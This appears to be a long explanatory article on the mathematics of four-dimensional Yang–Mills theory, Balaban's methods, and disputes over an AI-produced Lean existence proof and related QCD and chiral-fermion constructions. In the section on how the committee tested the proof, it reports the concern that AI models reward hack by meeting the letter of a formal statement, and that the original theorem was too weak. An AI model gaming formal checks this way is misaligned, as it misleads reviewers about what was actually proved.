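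Large fields need another argument, because the expansion in g gives no information about them. A calculation shows how unlikely they are. Let s² be the sum of the squared sizes of the entries of I − Uₚ. Wilson's action for the square is then exactly s²/g². A typical square has s between g and 2g. Suppose one calls the field large when s exceeds g ln(1/g), a simple version of Balaban's threshold. The weight of such a square is at most e^(−(ln 1/g)²). For g = 0.01, the threshold is 0.046 and the weight is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is already less than g⁴. As g shrinks, this bound falls faster than any fixed power of g.

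The proof can't discard these configurations because there are too many squares. Starting from g² = 1, the spacing must be halved about 100,000 times for the coupling to reach g = 0.01, and each halving multiplies the number of squares in the box by 16. An event with odds of one in a billion per square is then certain to happen somewhere, and almost every configuration contains an enormous number of large-field squares. The argument still works because these squares are sparse. Balaban treats them as islands surrounded by small fields and adds up the contributions of every possible arrangement of islands, with each square in an island contributing its own small factor.

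The islands are harder to handle in four dimensions than in three. In three dimensions the relevant coupling is g²a, which halves whenever the spacing does. If it starts at 1, it falls to about 0.001 after ten halvings, whereas in four dimensions g² falls only to 0.51 from the same start. As the lattice gets finer, the penalty for a large field therefore grows quickly in three dimensions but very slowly in four, where islands left over from many earlier steps can accumulate. In his last two papers on the subject, from 1989, Balaban added an operation to deal with these islands. Once an old island has become small compared with the current spacing, and the field around it has stayed small for long enough, the operation integrates over the island and absorbs the result into the action.

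### What Balaban proved

The goal of all this was a property called ultraviolet stability. ("Ultraviolet" refers to short wavelengths, and so to short distances.) For a box of side L in four dimensions it takes the form

e^(−c₁L⁴) ≤ Z/Z₀ ≤ e^(c₂L⁴),

where Z₀ is an explicit factor that contains the energy of empty space, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on the lattice spacing. Z itself can grow or shrink without limit as the lattice gets finer. The bounds mean that once one divides out a known factor, what remains depends on the physical size of the box and not on how finely one has divided it.

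Balaban proved this for three dimensions in 1985 and turned to four dimensions in five papers from 1987 to 1989. Mathematicians often credit these papers with a proof of ultraviolet stability in four dimensions, but some are more cautious. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) says only that Balaban "made progress" towards it. Balaban's papers are long, depend heavily on one another and are known for being very hard to read. The mathematical physicist John Dimock published three papers in 2013 and 2014 just to explain the method in a simpler theory without gauge fields.

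A Lean proof can help with this doubt, because its author can't just cite an estimate from a 1989 paper, but has to prove it in the code or list it as an assumption. If OpenAI's code proves the Balaban estimates it uses, confidence in them no longer depends on a few specialists having read the originals correctly.

Some independent evidence about Z comes from Chatterjee, who, according to the same paper on the two-dimensional theory, calculated the leading term of the free energy (essentially the logarithm of Z) for U(N) lattice theories in three and four dimensions. In a suitable limit, this term agrees with the free energy of a Gaussian theory, in which the fields do not interact. This agreement supports the picture of nearly free fields at short distance, but it concerns only the leading term, and an interacting theory depends on the corrections.

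### From bounds to a continuum limit

Ultraviolet stability concerns Z, a single number for each lattice, and is far from enough to construct a quantum field theory. A theory consists of the averages of many different quantities. Obtaining them requires following each quantity through all the averaging steps and showing that its average converges as the original lattice gets finer. Balaban's published work did not do this for Yang–Mills theory, establish the axioms, or go beyond a finite box.

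Following a quantity through the steps is difficult. The action on the unit lattice determines the averages of the coarse matrices V, but each V is a complicated mixture of fine matrices, and a Wilson loop made from V's is not the same as a Wilson loop in continuous space. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* notes that the relation between the two is unclear even for pure Yang–Mills theory in two dimensions, where mathematicians already have a good continuum theory to compare with.

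In four dimensions, the average of every ordinary Wilson loop goes to zero as the lattice spacing goes to zero. To leading order, the logarithm of the average contains a negative term proportional to g² times the number of links in the loop. Halving the spacing ten times multiplies the number of links by 1,024 but reduces g² by only about half, so this term grows roughly 500-fold. A useful construction has to divide out the vanishing factor or use other quantities, such as fields smoothed over a fixed physical distance.

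The more informative of the two ways to get from bounds to a limit is to compare neighbouring spacings. One calculation starts at spacing a and another at a/2, with the coupling adjusted by the running rule. After one averaging step, the second calculation is on the same lattice as the first, with nearly the same action. If one can show that the difference between their final results shrinks fast enough with each further halving, the results converge to a single answer at a known rate.

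The other way is compactness, which gives only weak existence. If the average of some quantity always lies between −3 and 3, whatever the spacing, the averages need not converge as the spacing shrinks. They could alternate between 1 and −1, for example. But an infinite sequence of numbers in that range always has a subsequence that converges, such as every second term in this example. For a list of quantities, one picks a subsequence on which the first converges, then a subsequence of that one on which the second also converges, and so on down the list. This yields a limit for every quantity with almost no work. But another subsequence might have produced a different limit, and the limit may be useless. For ordinary Wilson loops, the argument would give a limit of zero for every loop.

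The committee wrote that OpenAI had proved the existence of the theory's "proper continuum limit". After the release of the Lean code, Woit wrote that OpenAI had proved a compactness-type existence result, without a mass gap or comparable properties. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a limit along a subsequence is still a limit, and the committee's own tests had by then confirmed that the theory is Yang–Mills theory. But if Woit is right, the proof may need much less than full control of the averages at every scale.

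### Reaching infinite distances

Before 2026, the infinite-volume limit looked like the harder of the two. In the official description of the Clay problem, Jaffe and Witten wrote that there was "ample indication" that known methods could be extended to construct Yang–Mills theory on a four-dimensional torus, which is a box with opposite faces joined. They thought even that would be a major breakthrough, and they knew of no promising method for going from the torus to infinite space.

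The obstacle is that the coupling g grows with distance. Balaban's expansions work as long as g is small, so the averaging can continue only until the spacing approaches the size of a proton. That is enough for a small box, because few variables are left by then and one can bound the last integral directly. In a box a thousand times wider in each direction, a trillion times as many variables are left, and they interact strongly. Further averaging would need a method that doesn't rely on weak coupling, and nobody had one that worked for this range of couplings.

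A mass gap would make the infinite-volume limit much easier to take. With a gap, the walls' effect on a measurement in the middle of the box falls off exponentially with their distance, so moving them further away soon makes no difference. OpenAI did not prove a gap, and Woit was "a bit confused" about what it could mean to have an infinite-volume limit without knowing enough about it to tell whether there is a gap.

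A theory can have such a limit without a gap. One example is four-dimensional lattice theory with the group U(1), which Alan Guth, and separately Jürg Fröhlich and Thomas Spencer, showed in the early 1980s has a phase with massless particles when the coupling is weak. For U(1), certain inequalities show that the averages change in only one direction as the box grows, which forces them to converge. No one knows of similar inequalities for SU(3), but compactness works for any group, and it applies to a growing box in the same way as to a shrinking spacing.

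OpenAI's models may have found a way to control strongly interacting fields over long distances, which would be a major new idea. Or they may have used the short-distance bounds to ensure that the limit is not trivial, and relied on compactness for the rest of the construction. Woit's description of the code suggests the second, as does the lack of a mass gap result, since control over long distances would probably reveal something about how correlations fall off. The committee's statement that OpenAI had followed the theory "all the way to infinite distances" is consistent with both.

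### Credit for earlier work

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but did not name that work. Balaban's is the obvious candidate, because it is the only work the committee had singled out as important to the proof. But the committee had called Balaban's ideas "among" the important elements, which implies there were others.

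Any construction from Wilson's lattice relies on Wilson's action and, for reflection positivity, on a theorem that Konrad Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved in 1978. The statement gives no details on whether OpenAI's manuscript properly credits this earlier work.

The committee was well placed to notice a missing reference to Balaban because Jaffe wrote several papers with him and John Imbrie in the 1980s. Those papers applied the same methods to a simpler gauge theory with a Higgs field. Jaffe therefore also has a personal interest in seeing that line of work recognized, although nobody has disputed the committee's finding.

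Missing citations do not affect the validity of the theorem, and Lean cannot detect them, but they make the proof harder to understand because readers will struggle to tell which parts of its 1,147 pages are new. A specialist who knows that an estimate comes from Balaban's 1985 paper on background fields can look up why it has that form and concentrate on where the new argument differs from the old one.

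It also affects how much of the achievement belongs to the AI. Woit saw "little in the way of the new ideas" that the problem requires. On that view, OpenAI's models mostly completed a programme that people had designed. That would still be remarkable, because Balaban's papers had been available for more than 35 years and no one had completed the programme. To judge the AI's contribution fairly, readers need a list of which steps are Balaban's, which come from others and which are new. The committee has said it will continue to review the fairness of attribution as well as correctness, and will recruit experts to help. Under its rules, quoted by Woit, its members will "not seek academic credit for the discoveries produced by AI models".

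*Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* describes OpenAI's result in a footnote as a rigorous construction that builds in part on Balaban's work, and adds that the proof was not yet public.

### Alpöge, Sussman and the other submissions

Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had also been using AI to work on rigorous Yang–Mills theory and posting their material publicly before OpenAI's announcement. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and became much better known in November for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library have full confidence in that proof after computer checks.

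Their Yang–Mills work was much less settled when Woit described it in late October. They had posted a manuscript of roughly a thousand pages on the three-dimensional theory. They also said they had an existence proof for the four-dimensional theory in infinite space, but it was tens of thousands of pages long and no one had checked it, and Woit called it useless in that form.

The three-dimensional manuscript may be the more valuable part for now. A complete, readable construction in three dimensions would show how to get from ultraviolet stability to the averages of physical quantities, and Balaban also worked in three dimensions before moving to four. The manuscript is a thousand pages long, which a determined group could read. Three dimensions are easier than four because the coupling falls much faster as the lattice spacing shrinks, and the result would not count towards the Clay prize.

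For the four-dimensional theory, OpenAI's proof is the stronger evidence, since it has passed Lean's check and the committee's tests. A second proof by a different method might still establish properties of the limit that OpenAI's does not. If both proofs produced the same theory, that would help answer the worry that a compactness argument leaves the limit undetermined. Woit doesn't date Alpöge and Sussman's four-dimensional proof, so we can't tell from his account whether it came before the one OpenAI's models produced on 9 September. The committee's statement of 25 November doesn't suggest that OpenAI's proof draws on Alpöge and Sussman's work.

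Douglas and colleagues did not say who wrote the other submissions the committee has received, so it is not known whether Alpöge and Sussman wrote any of them. The committee will review these submissions as time permits and publish its assessment of each one it reviews, but does not promise to review them all.

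## Does the theorem settle the existence half of the Millennium problem?

Lean has checked the theorem about pure Yang–Mills theory, so the open question is what the theorem states. OpenAI's announcement described the theorem as part of the Clay Institute's Millennium problem. The committee seems to agree, since Antipov reported on 12 November that it considered the existence half solved and the mass gap open. But Woit wrote that claims to have solved half the problem are "simply untrue".

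Both sides accept that OpenAI has not proved a mass gap. They disagree about whether obtaining a limit by compactness proves existence, which depends on what else OpenAI has proved about that limit.

### What the theorem states

An existence theorem of this kind is about averages. Let O₁, …, Oₙ be quantities that gauge transformations don't change, such as Tr(F²) smeared over small regions. From their averages on the lattice, the theorem has to produce numbers S(O₁, …, Oₙ) such that

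S(O₁, …, Oₙ) = lim ⟨O₁ ⋯ Oₙ⟩ as k → ∞, with spacing aₖ → 0 and box size Lₖ → ∞,

and these numbers have to satisfy the axioms. (Each quantity usually needs a rescaling factor that depends on the spacing as well.)

Full convergence requires every sequence of spacings and box sizes to give the same numbers, whereas weak existence requires only one sequence that works. In a formal statement, the only difference may be "for every" instead of "there exists".

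OpenAI's theorem covers both the zero-lattice-spacing and infinite-volume limits of the pure theory in four dimensions. By Antipov's account, it doesn't establish that the infinite-volume limit is unique, so at least for the size of the box, it proves only that a limit exists. It is less clear whether the same is true for the lattice spacing. Woit describes the whole result as existence by compactness, but OpenAI might have proved full convergence in a box of fixed size and used compactness only to enlarge the box. In that case, the result on the short-distance part of the problem, which Balaban worked on, would be stronger than Woit's description suggests.

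The Clay problem covers the compact simple groups, which are the families SU(N), SO(N) and Sp(N) and five exceptional groups. The coupling weakens at short distance for all of them, and OpenAI's manuscript uses both SU(3) and SU(5), so the method isn't tied to one group. Douglas and colleagues don't specify the groups, observables or axioms in their statement of 25 November. Those are in the formal statement in the committee's GitHub repository.

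### How the committee tested it

According to Xena's post about Lean, AI-written code is informative only after some tests. One worry in the post is that AI models "reward hack", meaning they use a trick to satisfy the letter of a task. By 12 November nobody had systematically run these tests for the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October.

The Yang–Mills code got more attention. According to Antipov, the committee checked the formal statements, what the proof depends on, and whether the code runs. In a later article, Antipov wrote that the committee published a positive assessment on 10 November and noted several unresolved questions.

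Members of the committee used Astra, an OpenAI model, to study the code, and they acknowledged that they didn't yet fully understand the proof. Their incomplete understanding doesn't weaken a theorem that Lean has checked. Using an OpenAI model to read OpenAI's code is more of a concern, because if Astra misdescribed a definition, the committee could miss the kind of problem it was looking for.

The committee did find such a problem. OpenAI's original theorem had a weakness, which led the committee to write stronger tests. Douglas and colleagues describe that theorem as the test OpenAI had offered of its own claim, which suggests that the stronger tests are also formal statements for the code to prove. If so, Lean, not Astra, determined whether the submission passed.

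The statement of 25 November doesn't list the tests or explain what the original theorem left out. But a theorem can refer to Wilson's lattice throughout and still fail to single out Yang–Mills theory. For example, it might establish only that, for some choice of coupling at each spacing, the lattice averages have a limit that satisfies the axioms. One could prove this by keeping the coupling fixed as the spacing shrinks, which leaves all separate points uncorrelated in the limit.

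One could also let β = 6/g² grow too fast. At leading order, the correlation length for SU(3), counted in lattice spacings, grows like e^(1.2β). Halving the spacing should double this length, which requires raising β by only about 0.58. If β went from 6 to 12 instead, the length would grow about 1,300-fold. After a few such steps, the fields in any region of fixed size would hardly interact, and the limit would amount to eight copies of the free electromagnetic field.

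Both limits come from Wilson's action, and neither is Yang–Mills theory. Requiring a non-zero correlation between separate points excludes the fixed-coupling limit. The free limit is harder to exclude. Physicists usually recognise an interacting theory by averages that depart from the Gaussian pattern, but the natural observable here, Tr(F²), departs from it even when the gluons are free, because the square of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian. For example, if X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (X² − 1)³ is 8, whereas the average cube of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 is 0.

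Short distances provide a better test. The correlation between Tr(F²) at two points a distance r apart is proportional to 1/r⁸ in the free theory and, at leading order, to g⁴/r⁸ in Yang–Mills theory, where g is the coupling at distance r. If g² is 1 at some distance, halving that distance ten times reduces g² to 0.51. The correlation multiplied by r⁸ therefore falls to about a quarter of its original value in Yang–Mills theory, but doesn't change in the free theory.

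In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the Clay problem, Jaffe and Witten ask for this sort of agreement, with correlations at short distances matching what physicists predict from the weakening of the coupling. It isn't clear from the committee's statement whether its tests check for this. But the submission passed them, and the committee now treats the limit as Yang–Mills theory.

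### What compactness leaves open

A sequence of probability distributions on the number line shows both the power and the weakness of a compactness argument. The even-numbered distributions are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the odd-numbered ones are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Each has at least 95% of its probability between −4 and 4. More generally, for any percentage below 100, a single interval contains at least that much of the probability of every distribution in the sequence, so no probability escapes to infinity. Yuri Prokhorov's theorem then guarantees that some subsequence converges.

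But the even terms give variance 1 and the odd terms give variance 4, and Prokhorov's theorem does not determine which to use. If the variance represented something measurable, such as the ratio of two glueball masses, the theory would not predict its value.

A limit obtained by compactness does keep some properties of the sequence. All the distributions in the example are symmetric about zero, so every limit is too. Likewise, Wilson's lattice theories are reflection positive, so any limit of them is as well.

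Strict inequalities, however, can fail in the limit. For example, normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on all have positive variance, but their limit puts all its probability on the single value 0. To rule this out, one has to show that the variances stay above some fixed positive number. The mass gap is a strict inequality, and so is non-triviality, which requires some measure of the interaction to be nonzero. Neither is guaranteed in the limit just because it holds on every finite lattice.

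*SU(2) Yang-Mills* (2026), an independent paper on the group SU(2), lists four separate results that its own lattice estimates leave unproved: the existence of the continuum limit, the uniqueness of the infinite-volume theory, the identification of the limit as non-trivial Yang–Mills theory, and the mass gap. It also notes that rotational symmetry and non-triviality would need separate proofs.

It also gives a precise condition for the better route to a continuum limit, the comparison of neighbouring spacings. Let Fₖ(C) be the suitably rescaled average for a loop C after k refinements of the lattice. It is enough to prove

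|Fₖ₊₁(C) − Fₖ(C)| ≤ M/(k+1)^(1+δ)

for some M, which may depend on the loop, and some δ greater than zero. With M = 1 and δ = 1, for example, all the changes after the hundredth refinement add up to at most about 0.01, so the averages settle on one value. *SU(2) Yang-Mills* doesn't prove such a bound. If OpenAI's code contains one, "existence by compactness" is too harsh a description of its continuum limit.

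### The exclusion in the official description

The Clay description contains more than one standard of existence. The formal problem requires only a non-trivial theory that satisfies the axioms. In the paragraphs before it, Jaffe and Witten also ask for a local field for each gauge-invariant polynomial in the field strength and its derivatives. They want a stress tensor, which measures energy and momentum at each point, and an operator product expansion, a rule for replacing two fields at nearby points with a sum of single fields.

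Woit relies on a rule in a footnote on page 12, where Jaffe and Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution to the existence part" of the problem, "unless one also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit". Their examples of such properties are the existence of a mass gap and the axioms.

The footnote is attached to a sentence about going from a finite box to infinite space, which Jaffe and Witten thought would become possible once someone had proved a mass gap that doesn't shrink as the box grows. A compactness argument is the obvious way to take that limit without proving such a gap, but under the footnote, a proof that does so doesn't settle the existence part. OpenAI's proof takes the infinite-volume limit without a gap, so if the rule applies to any proof, it applies to this one.

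The day after the Lean code's release, Woit quoted the footnote and argued that it excludes OpenAI's proof, because OpenAI has "not separately established the mass gap or properties comparable to it". Woit is right that the proof needs the exception, but whether the proof qualifies for it depends on how one reads the words "such as".

If existence requires both the mass gap and the axioms, nobody can solve the existence half by compactness without also proving the gap, and OpenAI has no claim to half the problem. But the formal problem lists existence and the gap as separate things to prove, and it puts the axioms under existence. "Such as" also normally introduces examples, not a complete list. The more natural reading is that existence doesn't require the gap. A limit found by compactness can then count once other arguments have shown that it is a non-trivial Yang–Mills theory and satisfies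 the axioms.

The footnote makes almost no difference to a claim to the full prize, since a full solution has to include the mass gap and the axioms anyway. It matters mainly for claims to have solved one part, like OpenAI's.

### Does the limit have to be unique?

Antipov reports that the infinite-volume limit may not be unique. That need not count against the theorem, because the Clay problem asks for a proof that *a* theory exists. Some well-understood theories have more than one infinite-volume limit for good physical reasons.

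Jaffe and Witten describe an example in two dimensions. The energy of a single field φ has two equally low valleys, say near φ = 3 and φ = −3. In a finite box there is one theory, in which the field is equally likely to be in either valley. As the box grows, the whole field becomes less likely to move between the valleys, and in infinite space there are two separate theories. Each satisfies the axioms, with a single vacuum and a mass gap.

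Taking the limit of the finite boxes without choosing a valley gives an equal mixture of the two. The average of φ is 0, but the average of φ(x)φ(y) is about 9 however far apart x and y are, because both points are always in the same valley. Distant measurements never become independent, so the mixture violates the axiom requiring a single vacuum. Mathematicians can often split such a mixture into its pure parts, but that takes an additional argument.

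Physicists expect pure SU(3) theory to have only one infinite-volume limit. If OpenAI's theorem doesn't rule out different limits along different sequences, that is probably a limitation of the proof rather than a property of gluons.

Mathematicians have proved much more about simpler theories. *Stochastic quantization and Osterwalder-Schrader axioms for quantum field theory models* (2026) reviews results on a single field with a quartic interaction. In three dimensions and at weak coupling, Duch, Hairer, Yi and Zhao showed that the infinite-volume theory is the only equilibrium of a certain random equation. They also proved all the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms and the exponential decay of correlations. Such a result singles out the theory, so the question of weak existence doesn't arise. No comparable result is known for four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory.

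### Which axioms hold?

Symmetry under shifts in space is fairly easy to obtain. A box with opposite faces joined looks the same from every lattice point, and as the lattice spacing shrinks this becomes symmetry under all shifts.

Rotations are harder because neither the lattice nor the box has the full symmetry. The effect of the lattice should fade, since the terms that break the symmetry shrink with every averaging step. For the box, a standard argument compares it with a tilted copy and shows that both have the same infinite-volume limit, but this argument requires uniqueness, which is lacking here.

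Averaging the limit over all orientations would restore the symmetry but might destroy reflection positivity. The original limit is known to have that property only for mirror planes aligned with the lattice. Each tilted copy has it for its own tilted planes, so the average might not have it for any plane.

So OpenAI's claim is most open to doubt on rotational symmetry and the single vacuum. There is indirect evidence that the theorem includes both axioms. The existence half of the Clay problem requires them, so if the committee judged that half solved, it presumably found them in the code. Woit, who had good reason to point out a missing axiom, complained only about the mass gap and "comparable properties". But Antipov's account of the committee's judgement is second-hand, and "comparable properties" could include the single vacuum.

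| Property of the limit | Does compactness provide it? | Status in OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exists in infinite four-dimensional space | Yes, given suitable bounds | Proved |
| Same for every sequence of boxes | No | Not proved, according to Antipov |
| Reflection positivity | Yes, if the lattice theories have it | Automatic for Wilson's lattice |
| Symmetry under all rotations | No | Implied by the committee's reported verdict |
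| Single vacuum | No | Implied by the committee's reported verdict |
| Is Yang–Mills theory | No | Passed the tests of Douglas and colleagues |
| Mass gap | No | Not proved |

### Who decides whether it counts

The physicist who writes 4 gravitons had not expected AI to take on Yang–Mills theory so soon after the Navier–Stokes problem. The reason was that the Yang–Mills problem looked partly social, not that the mathematics was difficult. Someone would have to convince people that a particular construction meets the requirements. The post suggests that one person in this field could be certain of having solved the problem while another was equally certain that the solution was unsatisfactory.

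Jaffe's opinion is especially important because he co-wrote the footnote and sits on the committee. Douglas, according to 4 gravitons, has followed progress on the problem for twenty years. If both have concluded that OpenAI solved the existence half, the strict reading of the exclusion is hard to defend. However, their signed statement of 25 November is more cautious. Douglas and colleagues put "the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" in its title but never mention the Millennium problem.

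OpenAI wrote that existence is "part of" the problem, which is true whatever the theorem contains. Readers could not tell from this wording that the proof might rely on a method the problem's authors had specifically restricted, so Woit's complaint that it was misleading is fair. The further claim that OpenAI has *not* solved the existence half goes beyond the evidence, because it depends on either the strict reading of the footnote or a missing axiom that Woit has not identified.

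The Clay Institute is not known to have ruled on the question, and it may never need to, because it has no procedure for certifying half of a problem. Under the rules it adopted in 2018, it considers only complete solutions, and only after they have been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted them.

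## What is in the QCD and "completion of the Standard Model" proofs?

The Clay problem leaves out matter particles, but OpenAI's announcement led with two theories that contain them. The manuscript's version of QCD is an SU(3) gauge theory whose quarks are represented on the lattice as Wilson fermions. Its "completion of the Standard Model" is an SU(5) theory with chiral fermions.

These two results have been checked much less than the one for pure Yang–Mills theory. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues refer to "various Lean proofs" without specifying which theories the code covers or describing the known problems they listed with the release. Woit noted that their assessments of the QCD and SU(5) material are far from complete. So nobody has yet confirmed that the theorems proved for these theories are the ones OpenAI announced, as the committee did for pure Yang–Mills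 theory.

### Why a lattice multiplies fermions

The equation for a fermion contains a rate of change. On a lattice with spacing a, the natural substitute is the difference between the values at a point's two neighbours, divided by the distance between them, [ψ(x+a) − ψ(x−a)]/2a. For a wave of momentum p, this gives i sin(ap)/a times the wave. If the wave is long compared with a, the factor is close to ip, the correct value. But sin(ap) is also zero at ap = π, where the wave changes sign from each point to the next. The two neighbours of any point then have equal values, so their difference is zero, as it is for a wave that doesn't vary at all. The lattice equation therefore describes a second, unwanted particle.

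In four dimensions, each of the four components of momentum can be near 0 or near π/a, so one intended particle becomes 16. Each component near π/a swaps left and right, because the sine slopes downwards there instead of upwards. If the intended particle is left-handed, the 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 particles with an even number of swaps are left-handed, and the 4 + 4 = 8 with an odd number are right-handed.

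Physicists call this problem doubling. The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem shows that, under modest assumptions, no lattice equation can simultaneously have the right continuum behaviour, avoid the extra particles and keep left and right separate in the usual way. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) starts from this theorem.

Wilson gave up the last of these. He added a term proportional to (1 − cos(ap))/a for each direction, which is zero for the intended particle and 2/a for each component of momentum at π/a. The 15 extra particles get masses of 2/a, 4/a, 6/a or 8/a, and become infinitely heavy as the spacing goes to zero. A mass term always couples a left-handed field to a right-handed one. This preserves gauge symmetry in QCD, where both fields carry the same colour, but breaks it in the weak force. The left-handed electron has weak charge and the right-handed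 electron has none, so a gauge transformation changes only the left-handed field.

### QCD with Wilson quarks

OpenAI's models finished the QCD proof nine days after the Yang–Mills proof, which suggests that they extended the same method. Adding quarks multiplies the weight e^(−S) of each gauge field by one determinant for each kind of quark. With Wilson fermions, these determinants are real. Osterwalder and Seiler proved in 1978 that Wilson's lattice theory is reflection positive with or without quarks, so any continuum limit is also reflection positive.

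The quark masses need more care because Wilson's extra term mixes left and right, which lets the interactions shift each quark's mass by an amount of order g²/a. At a spacing of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a typical value in simulations, 1/a corresponds to about 4,000 MeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses), while the up quark has a mass of about 2 MeV. One has to tune the lattice mass parameter to cancel the shift almost exactly, and more exactly each time the spacing halves. If the cancellation fails, the quarks can become infinitely heavy as the spacing goes to zero and drop out, which leaves pure Yang–Mills theory.

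Proving only that a limit exists for some choice of mass parameters would therefore not be enough to establish QCD. The committee found a similar weakness in the pure theory's formal theorem. A good assessment of the QCD material would show whether one can choose the quark masses freely and whether the quarks still interact in the limit.

Woit's complaint about the QCD material is that it contains none of the physics one would like to see, such as light pions, confinement and baryons. Each of these is a separate open problem:

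- Pions have a mass of about 140 MeV, against 938 MeV for the proton, although both consist of light quarks. Physicists explain this by an approximate symmetry between left- and right-handed quarks that the vacuum breaks. The explanation predicts that if the light quarks had a quarter of their mass, pions would have half of theirs. Wilson fermions spoil the symmetry at any finite spacing, so a proof would first have to show that it returns in the limit.
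- Confinement means that no experiment ever finds a quark alone. With quarks in the theory, pulling a quark and an antiquark apart eventually creates a new pair between them, so the energy stops growing with distance. The usual test for the pure theory, which uses large Wilson loops, then no longer works.
- Baryons are bound states of three quarks, such as the proton. Simulations give their masses accurately, but no theorem shows that the continuum theory contains them.

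An existence proof doesn't have to derive the particles, so none of this counts against OpenAI's theorem. But without that derivation, the theorem adds nothing yet to what physicists can say about protons, even if it is entirely correct.

### Keeping only the left-handed particles

A chiral theory needs fermions that stay left-handed. One physicist who works on this problem told the American Physical Society (APS) that no calculation at the energies experiments now reach requires a fully defined chiral gauge theory, though calculations about the hot early Universe might. The deeper worry was that a theory nobody can fully simulate, even in principle, is ill defined.

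Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found the most successful way round doubling in the 1990s, and Neuberger later put it into a compact form. Set a = 1, and let γ₅ be the matrix that is +1 on fields of one handedness and −1 on the other. Starting from Wilson's operator W, which includes the extra term, define

H = γ₅(W − 1), D = 1 + γ₅ sign(H),

where sign(H) replaces every positive eigenvalue of H by +1 and every negative one by −1. D is the overlap operator. For the intended particle at zero momentum, W = 0, so H = −γ₅ and D = 1 − γ₅² = 0, which means that the particle is massless. For the 15 others W is 2, 4, 6 or 8, so H is a positive multiple of γ₅, its sign is γ₅ and D = 2. All of them are heavy, as with Wilson's method.

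Martin Lüscher showed in 1998 that D has an exact symmetry between left and right at any spacing if one uses a slightly modified definition of handedness, γ₅(1 − D). This makes it possible to keep the left-handed half of the fermion field and discard the other half.

But W depends on the gauge field, and so does the modified definition of handedness, so the set of left-handed fields changes whenever the gauge field changes. Integrating over the fermions still gives one factor multiplying e^(−S) for each gauge field, but that factor is now complex, and the construction determines only its magnitude. This leaves a phase to choose for every gauge field. A careless choice would give different phases to two configurations that differ only by a gauge transformation, or make the phase depend strongly on fields very far apart.

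Sometimes no good choice exists, and physicists say the theory has an anomaly. For a U(1) force, the cubes of the charges of all the left-handed fields must add up to zero. Thorngren, Preskill and Fidkowski note in *Chiral Gauge Theories from Symmetry Disentanglers* that each of the Standard Model's three generations passes this test. A generation is a set of 15 left-handed fields, counting right-handed particles as left-handed antiparticles. In units of one sixth, the U(1) charges are 1 for six quark fields, −4 for three antiquarks, 2 for the other three antiquarks, −3 for the electron and neutrino, and 6 for the positron. The cubes add up to 6 − 192 + 24 − 54 + 216 = 0.

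### From Lüscher's result to Craig's

Lüscher also showed in 1998 how to choose the phase for U(1) theories that pass the test. He shrank the gauge potential A smoothly to zero, where the choice is easy, and kept track of how the phase has to change. This works only if the field strength stays small throughout, because otherwise an eigenvalue of H can reach zero, where its sign is undefined. Lattice theorists call a gauge field "admissible" if its field strength is small on every elementary square.

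For U(1), halving the potential A halves the field strength, so an admissible field stays admissible. For larger groups, the field strength also contains a commutator that is quadratic in A. Suppose that at some point the derivative terms contribute 10 and the commutator contributes −10, so the field strength is zero. Halving A changes these to 5 and −2.5, and the field strength becomes 2.5. Because shrinking A can increase the field strength, Lüscher's path may leave the admissible region.

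According to Craig, other researchers had solved special cases, including the electroweak force without magnetic flux in its U(1) part, but not the general problem. Craig replaced Lüscher's path with a sequence of finer lattices. The construction first fills in a smooth gauge field between the original links, then uses it to compute new link matrices at one third of the spacing, one ninth, and so on. Comparing the left-handed fields on the coarser and finer lattices at each refinement gives a small contribution to the rule for choosing the phase. Anomaly cancellation makes these contributions shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Craig also had to prove that following the rule around any closed loop of gauge fields returns the phase to its starting value.

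The result covers SU(5) with one generation of fermions, and therefore also the Standard Model's gauge group, which is a subgroup of SU(5). The gauge field stays on the original lattice. The finer lattices are used only to choose a phase for the fermions, and the paper does not take the continuum limit of the theory. Craig therefore calls the result a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model.

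GPT-6 Astra did much of the mathematics. According to Newsroom America, Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case. Astra suggested how to carry the force fields onto finer grids, showed that the comparisons converge, and led the detailed proof. Three specialists in lattice field theory, Maarten Golterman, Andreas Kronfeld and Yigal Shamir, reviewed the proof. Woit, citing the paper, reports that Astra also ran tests that Craig and colleagues had proposed, including verification in Lean.

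Woit thought the paper was a modest advance on a programme that physicists had abandoned for good reasons, but found it far more readable than OpenAI's mathematics papers. The string theorist Edward Witten was more impressed. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026), he wrote that Craig had overcome the difficulties of the nonabelian case and finally constructed a lattice version general enough for the Standard Model.

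### Witten's alternative

Witten's note describes a simpler route, which a physicist named Hsu proposed independently. It also starts from an admissible lattice gauge field and fills in a smooth field between the links. But instead of putting the fermions on a lattice, it leaves them in continuous space, where doubling never arises. For a smooth background field the fermions contribute

|det D| e^(−iπη),

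where D is now the ordinary continuum operator for the left-handed fermions. The size |det D| is unambiguous. To get the phase, one treats four-dimensional space as the boundary of a five-dimensional one and extends the gauge field into it. The number η measures the imbalance between positive and negative eigenvalues of a related operator in five dimensions. The result could depend on how one chose the extension, and it turns out not to exactly when the theory has no anomaly. (Fields that are topologically twisted, called instantons, need an extra step.)

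This works for any gauge group and any anomaly-free set of fermions, so a lattice definition of the SU(5) theory no longer depends on the details of Craig's 123 pages. But Craig describes OpenAI's proof as starting from overlap fermions. If it uses Craig's measure, any mistake in that measure also affects the proof.

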